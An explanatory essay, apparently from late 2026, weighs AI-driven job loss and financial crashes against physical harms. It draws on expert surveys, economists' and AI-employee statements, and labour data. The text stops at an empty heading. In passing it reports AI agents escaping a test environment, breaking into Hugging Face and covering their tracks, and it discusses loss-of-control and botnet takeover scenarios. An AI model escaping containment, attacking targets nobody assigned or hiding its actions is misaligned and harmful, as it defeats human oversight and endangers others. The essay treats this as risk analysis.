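# Whether AI-driven economic disruption poses a greater near-term risk than direct physical harm

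## What exactly is being compared?

Over the next few years, artificial intelligence (AI) could do serious economic damage by taking away jobs, pushing down incomes or causing a market crash. It could also get people killed, through weapons, attacks, accidents or systems that slip out of human control. Researchers, officials and AI companies disagree about which danger is greater in the near term. The disagreement matters because governments have to prepare for both with the same limited staff and money.

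*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 AI experts, cites ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, under which organisations should rank risks by their impact weighted by their likelihood. A port authority can do that for two kinds of flood, but it is much harder to rank a lost job against a lost life. People who argue about AI also often use the same words for different comparisons.

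### The two harms

*Economic disruption* means large losses of jobs, income or asset values caused by the use of AI or by a boom and bust in AI investment. Suppose an insurer buys an AI system that can handle claims and dismisses most of its claims staff. Economists call this displacement, meaning that people lose their jobs because employers no longer need their work. If enough firms do the same within a few years, and the former staff cannot find comparable work, wages fall and unemployment spreads well beyond insurance. In a market crash, share prices based on expected AI profits fall, and the pension funds and lenders that counted on those profits lose money, whether or not AI has replaced any workers.

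*Direct physical harm* means death, injury or destruction that an AI system causes by its actions, or that people cause by using one, without an economic decline in between. For example, a small group might use an AI model to help it grow a dangerous virus, which it could not have done alone, and then release the virus. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) breaks a case like this into a hazard (a model with the relevant knowledge), an event (the release) and a consequence (mass injury and death).

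Weapons are one of four routes to physical harm. People can also use AI to attack infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals, mostly by hacking. An AI system can fail at a task on which lives depend, as when a clinical program recommends the wrong dose and nobody checks it. The fourth route is loss of control, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In the most extreme version, the system takes over vital infrastructure and kills millions of people, or everyone. The analysts interviewed for ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) disagreed sharply about how likely that is.

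Researchers usually don't sort AI risks into economic and physical ones. Bengio and colleagues divide them into malicious use, malfunctions, and "systemic" risks from wide deployment across society. They put labour markets in the systemic group and most physical dangers in the other two, but they also count fraud, which costs its victims money, as malicious use. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to consider ten areas of harm for each of 24 risks, including physical harm and financial loss. A single risk such as "weapons and cyberattacks" can therefore include both deaths and financial losses.

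A death counts as direct physical harm if it would have happened without any loss of jobs, income or wealth. If such a loss was a necessary cause, the death counts as a later effect of economic disruption. Neither classification depends on whether anyone intended harm. Chin similarly distinguishes first-order effects, such as mass unemployment, from second-order effects, such as the political instability that follows.

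### Cases on the border

A cyberattack that stops a hospital seems to cause economic and physical harm at once. Such attacks usually use ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation out of its computers until it pays. *Hacked to Pieces*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, links 74 ransomware attacks that hit 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021 to claims records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. It compares the attacked hospitals with others in the same state but outside the same local market, since close neighbours take in diverted patients. In the first week of an attack, the number of patients treated fell by 17–25% and Medicare revenue fell by 19–41%. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, in-hospital mortality rose by 34–38%, according to the published version's abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's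 *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

The lost revenue and the extra deaths result from the same attack. Patients in a hospital without working records, scanners or laboratories are in danger that same day, long before the accounts show a loss. After a 2024 attack on Synnovis, which runs laboratories for London hospitals, an investigation found that a long wait for a blood test had contributed to one patient's death, according to the BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* (2025). Hospital attacks therefore count as direct physical harm, while the lost revenue counts separately as economic harm and is usually smaller.

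These cases may not count as harm *from AI*. The American attacks all came before the launch of ChatGPT, and the BBC's account of the London one gives AI no role. They show what happens to patients when a hospital's systems go down, but not how much harm AI has done. Hospitals remain exposed. In October 2026 a cybersecurity incident led the University of New Mexico's health system to send ambulances elsewhere and cancel appointments at more than 30 clinics, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026). Think Global Health's *Cyberattacks Hit U.S. Health Care Hardest* describes the hackers who target the sector as "increasingly enabled by artificial intelligence". But an attacker who would have got in with older tools adds nothing to AI's share of the damage. That share includes only the extra attacks, or the worse ones, that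 AI makes possible, and their number is much harder to find than the total.

Fraud raises the opposite difficulty. A criminal who clones a grandson's voice to empty a pensioner's account misuses AI as deliberately as someone who builds a weapon with it, but the harm is economic because the victim loses savings. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), an OECD paper, likewise treats financial harm as a kind of harm to property. One emptied account is a disaster for the victim but doesn't disrupt an economy, so fraud matters to the comparison only in total, and Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common or severe AI-enabled scams are. Part of the loss is also a transfer, since the thief now has the money, whereas nobody gets what a displaced worker would have produced while out of work.

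Attacks on infrastructure can count as either economic disruption or physical harm. Perset and Aranda note that some jurisdictions count the financial system as critical infrastructure, so a register of AI incidents could list a disabled payment network and a wrecked power station under one heading. A payment failure is economic if it only costs money, but wrecking a power station is physical harm even if the attackers only wanted a ransom.

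The hardest case to classify is a crash caused by investors rather than by an AI system. Suppose companies borrow heavily to build data centres, the expected profits don't follow, and the fall in share prices causes several lenders to fail. On a narrow view, this is an ordinary financial mistake that happens to involve AI, as an earlier one involved railways. The definition of an AI incident in the OECD's *Name it to tame it* covers harm to which the development, use or malfunction of AI systems leads "directly or indirectly", but a share bubble fits only on a broad reading of "indirectly".

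Such a crash still counts as economic disruption, because people would lose jobs and savings over a bet on AI, and a finance ministry could hardly ignore it even if the software had worked as intended. But including it raises the economic risk relative to the physical one. A crash becomes more likely if AI disappoints, while mass job displacement and AI-assisted weapons become more likely if AI keeps improving. Economic disruption could therefore happen in either case, whereas large-scale physical harm depends mostly on AI improving. Anyone who thinks investors' errors should not be attributed to AI would exclude the crash and get a lower estimate of the economic risk.

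### Three meanings of "greater risk"

Even once the two harms are distinguished, "greater" is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists several technical uses of the word "risk", including two that matter here. One is the probability of an unwanted event. The other is that probability multiplied by a measure of how bad the event would be, also called expected harm. Risk analysts adopted the second use after an American study of reactor safety in 1975, and it is now standard in many fields. People who worry about catastrophes are often thinking instead about how bad the extreme case could be. A small chance of a very large loss is called a tail risk.

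An invented example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose someone has already decided how many lost jobs are as bad as one death, and measures all harm in the same units.

| Invented danger | Chance by 2030 | Harm if it happens | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slump in hiring | 60% | 10 | 6 |
| Financial crash | 20% | 50 | 10 |
| Engineered epidemic | 0.5% | 1,000 | 5 |

The slump is the most likely of the three, the crash has the largest expected harm, and the epidemic would be by far the worst if it happened. Three people could therefore agree on every number in the table and still each call a different one the greatest risk. The two economic dangers have a combined expected harm of 16, compared with 5 for the physical one.

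That lead is fragile. If the chance of the epidemic is 2% instead of 0.5%, its expected harm rises to 20 and the ranking reverses. The break-even point is 1.6%. Nobody can tell 0.5% from 2% by observation when the event has never happened, yet that difference decides the ranking in this example. Using 55% instead of 60% for the chance of a slump would hardly matter.

The two harms are also measured in different units. Analysts of accidents commonly measure severity by the number of people killed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. By that measure, a slump in hiring barely counts as a risk, however many people it ruins. An epidemic that mostly killed retired people could look mild if severity were measured only in lost income. Any claim that one harm outweighs the other therefore depends on some exchange rate between lives and money, stated or not.

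The probabilities also rest on different kinds of evidence. Estimates of job losses can draw on the regular employment counts of statistical agencies, although working out AI's share is difficult. There is no such record for an AI-enabled epidemic or a loss of control, so their probabilities have to come from expert estimates that need constant revision. Saeri and colleagues warn that their percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

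Two risks with the same average severity can differ in their chance of an extreme outcome. The experts gave a mean severity of 3.49, on a scale from 1 to 5, to both weapons and cyberattacks and "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race one another and release unsafe systems. But they put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks and 16.6% for competitive dynamics. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. Ranking the two risks by mean severity would not show this difference, though the margins of error overlap, so it may be noise.

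### Why the horizon is about 2030

The comparison depends on the period considered. A financial crash can take weeks, but job displacement usually takes longer, since firms have to buy the systems, reorganise the work and decide whom to keep. A rare disaster becomes more likely to occur at least once as the period lengthens. A danger with a 1% chance each year has about a 5% chance of striking within five years and a 22% chance within twenty-five. People who accept the same forecasts can therefore put jobs first if they are thinking about the next budget, or physical catastrophe first if they are thinking about the whole century.

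Saeri and colleagues asked about the five years to September 2030. They wanted a period short enough for experts to draw on existing trends, and long enough to allow for a sudden jump in what AI can do. A cut-off of about 2030 suits this comparison for the same reasons, and most of the relevant surveys use a similar date. It does slightly bias the comparison, because a worker displaced in 2029 may earn less for a decade, and a strict count to 2030 would miss most of that loss.

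How much can happen by then depends on the AI systems themselves. Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 could stall, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically. Reviewing evidence from before December 2025, they reported that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably complete some programming jobs that take a person about half an hour. They also reported that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. As of December 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and more than a billion people use AI.

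The same abilities can cause both harms. An agent that can write and test software unattended can do part of a programmer's job, and it can also search a hospital's network for a way in. In August 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had escaped a closed testing environment and reached the open internet. ABC News reported that about 700 agents then hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, and tried to cover their tracks. The testers had removed safeguards to find the limits of what the models could do, so the episode is better evidence of what the models can do than of how often deployed systems behave this way.

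## Who thinks which harm comes first, and why?

The Hugging Face break-in helped convince some people in the AI industry that a catastrophe could be close. Others think such fears distract from what AI is doing to jobs. Still others expect both harms to come slowly, or see them as a single problem. Few compare the two harms directly. They mostly argue that one will come sooner or gets too little attention, neither of which would make it the larger harm.

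### Economic harm first

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, argues that job disruption is the more immediate threat (Mills, 2026, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, Axios). He thinks AI will certainly affect jobs, but that the harm depends on whether firms use it to help their staff (augmentation) or replace them (automation), a choice governments can still influence. He worries that if the public hears only that AI will kill everyone, nobody will be able to talk about anything else.

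The argument's main strength is that it doesn't depend on a further breakthrough. But Mollick never says that the economic harm would be larger. He says people should "obviously" worry about the apocalypse, and his account of the job market is fairly mild. He reports that most of the chief executives he meets don't want pure automation, and he says jobs "tend to evolve". He puts jobs first because he thinks the effect is nearly certain and already on its way. Whether alarm about extinction crowds out other worries is a separate question.

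Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) presents a July statement from a group of economists, organised by Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. Its signatories say that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years, which could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They list large-scale job displacement among the risks and big gains in living standards among the opportunities. They want economists, officials and technology leaders to start building institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

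Korinek said the matter is urgent because AI may give societies only a few years to adapt, while steam, electricity and computers each gave them decades. Institutions take time to build, so a government that waits for certainty will act too late. Cunningham, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, added that "we are driving in the fog". On this reasoning, not knowing how large the shock will be is a reason to prepare for it.

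More than 200 people signed the statement at first, including 16 Nobel laureates, and the total was approaching 2,000 within days. Signatories ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* attributes that breadth to the organisers' decision to keep the text "tight and vague". According to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see where AI is taking*, the statement is 88 words long. It gives no probability, number of jobs or specific policy, and more than half of its ten-year horizon falls after 2030. It also doesn't mention weapons, accidents or loss of control, so we can't infer from a signature how the signatory would rank the two harms.

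John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected to the proposed remedy. He wrote that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing" and that he was glad nobody had tried to steer the steam engine. His argument against early intervention leaves open how large the disruption might be. Other economists doubt that there will be a large loss of jobs. A month before the statement, the Wall Street Journal had asked 16 leading economists about AI's effect on employment. Half expected no net change in jobs, five expected a net loss and three a net gain, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Many workers could still be displaced without a net change in jobs, if the new jobs go to different people in different places.

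Brynjolfsson sounded calmer a month later, when he saw "no sign of economy-wide job destruction" and considered a job apocalypse unlikely, though he expected entry-level jobs to suffer, according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026). This is consistent with the statement, which says only what AI *could* do. But the economists' case, like the case for worrying about physical catastrophe, then depends partly on an outcome that seems improbable, in this instance to one of its own organisers.

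The signature of Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, attracted particular notice. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, describes him as the field's most rigorous sceptic about AI and productivity, and reports that recent advances have made him more worried about near-term disruption. But in a July 2026 article, which Huxiu published in Chinese as *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), Acemoglu expects AI to be able to take over less than 5% of work completely in the next ten years. He points to Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program that was already 95% accurate in 1997 but brought consumers almost no benefit for two decades because of company takeovers, a poor choice of market and compatibility problems.

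Acemoglu now worries less about whether AI will matter and more about what its makers are trying to do with it. He says the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost all mental work, is effectively "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". His low forecast is compatible with this alarm. In a workforce of 100 million, 5% of the work is equivalent to five million jobs, and losses on that scale could devastate particular towns and trades without looking catastrophic in the national figures. He also has little patience with extreme dread of AI, which the same article describes, along with extreme excitement, as misplaced and a bad guide to how people should develop the technology.

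Acemoglu blames the industry's fixation on automation partly on the business models of large technology companies. Yet the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the statement, and Korinek was on leave at Anthropic when he helped organise it. Both companies stand to gain from the message, because a warning that AI could transform the economy is also a claim to investors that the product is powerful.

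### Physical catastrophe first

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), names three kinds of risk: loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and "serious economic disruption". In September 2026 he called for slower progress because of two developments, but neither has to do with jobs.

AI has begun to help build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Amodei says this has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, and that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. He also points to the Hugging Face incident, in which agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. They did little damage, but he worries that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do a catastrophic amount. He thinks that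 within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He believes that spending even an extra year or two on making AI systems act as people intend could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei estimates that the botnet could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even if nobody died, that would pass the catastrophe threshold that Saeri and colleagues used, which includes losses above $100 billion. People probably would die, since hospitals need working computers, but Amodei doesn't estimate how many. The botnet is the most specific near-term danger in his essay, but he doesn't say whether he considers it worse than mass unemployment.

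In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends on how carefully companies train and test their models and on whether they hold back the ones that look unsafe, so he rejects the idea that it is fixed. He proposes legislation that includes outside testing and limits on the speed of AI self-improvement. He opposes a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first and because he expects large benefits from AI.

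By then many employees of AI companies had made a similar argument. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter with 1,171 signatures, starts from the companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories argue that if the companies succeed, AI's capabilities may grow beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They say that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that no tools exist for coordinating a slowdown. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. They want the tools available in case a slowdown becomes necessary but are not asking for one now, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

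The letter followed several months of unsettling news. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, and that the company disclosed in June that its AI was writing more than 80% of its code. In July OpenAI first revealed that its agents had escaped. These events support the claim that AI can hack and speed up programming, but they are weaker evidence that it will soon escape human control for good.

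Like the economists, the employees kept their shared text short, and it mentions neither jobs nor deaths. Some signatories are more explicit in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes of a "deadly race", and Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, expects the consequences of misuse to grow every few weeks. Others worry more generally that societies won't adapt in time, which could apply equally to employment and weapons.

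Several Anthropic researchers warned in September that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Samuel Marks, another research lead, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen "in the next few years". If they are right about the stakes, the case for putting catastrophe first is that extinction would be irreversible, while governments can support people who lose their jobs and a country can recover from a crash.

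VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, consider the warnings impossible to check and note that nobody was calling the threat imminent. Hubinger's figure covers the ten years to 2036 and doesn't show how much of the risk he expects before 2030. Coxon wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger", which ranks AI development against other activities but doesn't compare AI's physical harm with its economic harm.

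Critics say AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would suit the firms already in the lead. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public, and that Anthropic's valuation might approach $2 trillion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but notes that Amodei's own company is winning it.

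The charge of marketing is unconvincing in Coxon's case. According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he gave up his equity in Anthropic to leave, which is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, though he could still be wrong about the risk. Marks cites commercial pressure as one reason companies keep building systems that frighten their own staff.

### Slower than either side fears

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that both utopian and dystopian accounts of AI mistakenly treat it almost as a separate species. They instead compare it to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies but which people still adopted and controlled. They later explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that by "normal" they do not mean mundane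 or predictable.

The argument depends on the delay between inventing something and using it. After researchers find a new method, companies have to build products with it, and then organisations have to change how they work. In fields where mistakes can kill, adoption may lag invention by decades. Before a hospital can replace its radiologists with a model that passes their exam, somebody has to test the model on local patients, settle who is liable for errors and redesign the work around it. Most of the harm from displacement would come only after those steps, as would most accidents with AI in critical jobs.

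Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan updated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They sort opinions by whether people take AI's power seriously and whether they take seriously the obstacles to a capable model changing society. They think many AI executives do only the first, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing AI down as the main way to stay safe. Kapoor and colleagues want to do both. For example, when someone predicts that AI will cure nearly all diseases, they reply that clinical trials take years, and then ask how to make the trials faster.

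They take recursive self-improvement seriously, but doubt that it is as close as Amodei thinks. Most tests of it use tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI has improved rapidly on those. Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents attempt open-ended research instead, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They see a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of task. If AI research is mostly the open-ended kind, automating it will take longer than one would expect from the benchmarks.

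Slow institutions offer much less protection against deliberate attacks. An insurer needs contracts, managers' approval and new procedures before it can replace its claims department, but a criminal can use a model to break into the insurer's network without any of these. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and powerful models to remain widely available. They therefore call for greater resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, which they consider the most neglected defence. If they are right, slow institutions reduce the risk of mass displacement by 2030 more than the risk of an AI-assisted attack, though Kapoor and colleagues don't draw that conclusion or rank the two harms.

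People who see AI as a normal technology and people who expect much faster progress disagree less about the near term than about later years. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) sets out what the first view shares with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. Both sides expect AI to behave mostly like an ordinary tool until a strong form of AGI exists. They also expect it to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks, and to be unsuitable where errors are unacceptable, until at least 2029. What happens after that depends on whether strong AGI arrives before 2030, which the two sides disagree about.

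Narayanan's view of jobs is close to Mollick's and Acemoglu's. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) reject the idea that AI naturally leads to replacing people, and attribute the bias towards automation partly to economic incentives and partly to the culture of computer science. Someone can therefore expect slow displacement and still want governments and companies to change course now.

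### One problem

*How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, treats mass automation as the setting in which the physical dangers arise. If AI can replace human labour in the most valuable fields, including science and AI research itself, society could change faster than its institutions can cope with. Companies and governments would have put AI systems in important positions, where a system that escaped control could do more damage. Automated laboratories could develop new weapons before anyone had a defence against them.

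80,000 Hours takes widespread unemployment seriously but thinks people who concentrate on it are missing "an even bigger story". It comes closer to an explicit ranking than Amodei's two essays or the employees' letter do. It puts human extinction and the permanent loss of human control first, and ranks unemployment lower partly because promising remedies already exist, such as a universal basic income. But its time frame is the next decade or so, and it thinks society should prepare even if the chance of such a rapid transformation is only about 10%.

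They also concede that the connection isn't essential. Terrorists could use AI to design a biological weapon even if hardly anyone had lost a job to it. And if some tasks prove hard to automate, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the transformation would be slower and easier to manage. On this argument, rapid automation would make several physical dangers worse, but at least one of them could arise without it, so "one problem" is too strong.

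AI researchers who disagree about the technology's physical dangers can still share a concern about its economic effects. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*, signed a 2023 statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He also signed the economists' statement "We Must Act Now", and said that leaving the outcome to market forces risked "leaving most citizens behind", as ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports. Yann LeCun, an equally prominent AI researcher, signed the economists' statement too, although he has called fears of extinction "preposterous".

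A union worried about its members' work and a group worried about human survival can both want AI companies to have less freedom, without agreeing on which harm is greater. This gives them a practical reason to campaign together. Backers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep people in charge of AI, include the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, as well as Pause AI and ControlAI, which campaign against the risk of extinction.

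### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei thinks self-improvement has already begun to speed up progress. If so, both harms could grow sharply before 2030, and forecasts based on past technologies will be too low. Kapoor and colleagues think open-ended research remains beyond AI agents, which would leave more time to adapt to both harms.

People also disagree about what the recent escapes and break-ins mean. Amodei thinks the same faults become more dangerous as models become more capable. Acemoglu asks whether the problem is superintelligence or "distorted intelligence", in a question reproduced by Gans (2026) in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, and he suspects the cause is the way companies build their models. If he is right, the remedy would be different, but the danger would not necessarily be smaller. According to Nolan's September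 article, executives at OpenAI and Anthropic say that stronger models mostly follow their users' intentions better, but that their lapses can be more serious. If failures become rarer but more serious, expected harm could rise or fall.

The dispute over jobs is about how quickly employers will reorganise work and whether the people they dismiss will find comparable jobs. Korinek fears that societies may have only a few years to adapt, whereas Acemoglu expects AI to take over only a small share of work within ten years. Employment figures should show within a few years whose forecast is more accurate.

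The risk of a catastrophe will be much harder to estimate by waiting. The chance of going four years without one is 96% if the annual risk is 1% and 99.6% if it is 0.1%, so four years without a catastrophe would be very weak evidence for the lower figure.

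## What has AI done to jobs so far, and how could the damage grow?

Four years after the launch of ChatGPT, American employment figures show no sign of mass displacement. Layoffs are rare by historical standards, and employers blame AI for only a small share of them. But firms have become reluctant to hire, and young people starting out in office jobs seem to be doing worse than before. AI is probably part of the reason.

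### From tasks to jobs

Most jobs consist of many tasks, and AI takes them over one at a time. Suppose a translation agency employs 100 people, who spend 40% of their time writing first drafts. Once AI can write the drafts, 60 people can handle the same orders, and the other 40 could lose their jobs.

But the agency's costs have fallen too. If competition forces it to lower its prices, customers may order more. A manufacturer that used to translate only its contracts might now translate its manuals too. Orders would have to grow by two thirds to keep all 100 people busy. That could happen in translation, but it is very unlikely in insurance claims, because cheaper processing doesn't increase the damage people need to claim for. Customers who don't order more still save money, and spending it creates work elsewhere, though often for different people.

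AI also creates new tasks for people, such as checking its drafts and deciding which texts are too sensitive to automate. Narayanan says supervision and checking are growing while the core of the work shrinks, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*. Amodei has moved to a similar view. In May 2025 he predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. By May 2026 he was suggesting that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10%.

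If AI did 90% of the work, keeping everyone employed on the remaining 10% would require output to grow tenfold and AI to stay bad at that 10%. Total employment therefore depends on whether demand and new tasks grow as fast as AI takes over old tasks.

### Why speed matters more than the final level

Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers, and 4,000 of them retire or move to other work each year. AI eventually does the work of 30,000 workers, which reduces the occupation to 70,000 however long the change takes. If it takes ten years, 40,000 people leave voluntarily in that time, so employers can shrink the workforce without dismissing anyone. If it takes two years, only 8,000 leave, and employers dismiss the other 22,000.

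The slow version also harms people, because 30,000 who would once have joined the occupation have to find other work. But many of them are still at school when the change begins and can train for something else. Layoff counts don't include them, so anyone looking for AI's effect has to examine hiring as well.

Economists interviewed for Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026) said that how painful the change will be also depends on how many kinds of jobs are affected at once. A dismissed translator can become an editor, unless publishers are cutting editors too. Alex Imas of the University of Chicago said that a slow change would cause familiar disruption, but that in a fast one "you can get really wacky things".

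### The national figures

*US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its earlier counts for September and October by 78,000 jobs. Yet unemployment fell to 4.0%, because 178,000 people left the labour force, which has shrunk by a million in a year. Carl Weinberg, an economist at High Frequency Economics, called the report "awesomely strong" and argued that employers can't add many jobs when almost everyone who wants one has one. *‘Welcome to the new zero’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that some economists think unemployment may now hold steady with almost no new jobs.

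One month's job total is poor evidence for or against displacement by AI. A shrinking labour force could hide some displacement, since people who lose their jobs and stop looking no longer count as unemployed, but retirement also shrinks the labour force. The sectors that lost jobs don't look like the ones AI would affect first. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000, transport and warehousing 13,000, and government 12,000. Manufacturing gained 13,000, helped by investment in AI.

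Figures on hiring and firing are more useful. In September employers laid off 1.6 million people, or 1% of their employees, and hired 5.4 million. By early November new claims for unemployment benefit were averaging 195,000 a week, which Lichtenberg reports as the lowest four-week average on record. If AI were putting large numbers of people out of work, some of them would be claiming benefits.

White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs, according to Irwin and Brown (2026) in *1m+ missing jobs*. In a report they describe, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and a group called RAISE US estimate that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace, mainly because employers hired fewer people.

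The 1.5 million figure relies on a trend line drawn through fifteen years of growth, so it is less certain than the 700,000, which is a count. The researchers say higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may explain part of the gap.

### Why company statements are weak evidence

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month, equivalent to 0.3% of the layoffs in September 2026. But the count depends entirely on what companies choose to announce.

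Some companies have reason to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs, because investors would rather hear that AI has made staff unnecessary than that the company hired too many people. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), says that some of these layoffs appear to reverse pandemic over-hiring or free up cash for AI investment. A firm that lays off its designers to pay for computing power hasn't automated their work, but they have still lost their jobs because of the AI boom. Such cuts therefore count as economic disruption, but not as displacement.

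The monthly figures are also suspiciously erratic. In May 2026 employers cited AI for 38,579 announced cuts, about 40% of the total, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. In October they cited it for 1,265, a 97% drop that changes in AI's abilities cannot explain. A few big announcements can dominate a single month, and companies may have found other explanations more convenient. Market and economic conditions have since overtaken AI as employers' most cited reason for cuts in 2026.

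But counts of announced layoffs leave out the graduates companies didn't hire. Goldman's own model, which doesn't rely on announcements, put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. That is more than twice the monthly average of announced layoffs, but still small compared with the millions of people the country's employers hire each month.

Surveys of firms also suggest a small effect. In Census Bureau data that SIEPR cites, only 5% of firms report any effect of AI on employment, and as many report gains as losses. Another study in the brief found that firms' employment grew by 10% in the two years after they adopted AI. AI may not have caused this growth, because a growing firm can more easily afford new technology and might have grown just as fast without it.

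Goldman also estimates that construction employment linked to data centres has risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the trend in construction generally. That is 111,000 more than the layoffs, but the difference doesn't measure AI's net effect on jobs. The layoff figure leaves out hires that were never made, and the construction figure is an estimate of how far one part of an industry has outgrown the rest. Most of the building jobs will also end when the data centres are finished. Until then, they do little for workers such as laid-off graphic designers, who may not have the skills to work as electricians or live near a site in Louisiana.

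### Call centres

Call centres are where AI would be most likely to displace people, because much of the work consists of answering similar questions in text or speech. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an October 2026 analysis by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, found that global headcount was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount had fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, most steeply in the latest, after never doing so in the previous 62.

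The decline in call-centre employment began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment grew in step with other office and administrative work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or fell while other white-collar work kept growing. A general slump in office hiring wouldn't produce that difference. Other causes are possible, since companies were looking for ways to cut customer-service costs long before chatbots could hold a conversation.

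The Philippines seems to be an exception. Its outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and has kept growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). That growth is compatible with a global decline. The Philippine figure covers information technology and other business services as well as call centres, and the industry can still expand in a low-wage country while it shrinks overall.

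The outcomes for workers who leave are more worrying than the fall in headcount. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8% of former call-centre workers who changed roles moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data jobs, where median pay was 7–13% higher. Half took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. In many of these countries, call centres had been one of the main routes into formal office work.

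### Young workers in exposed occupations

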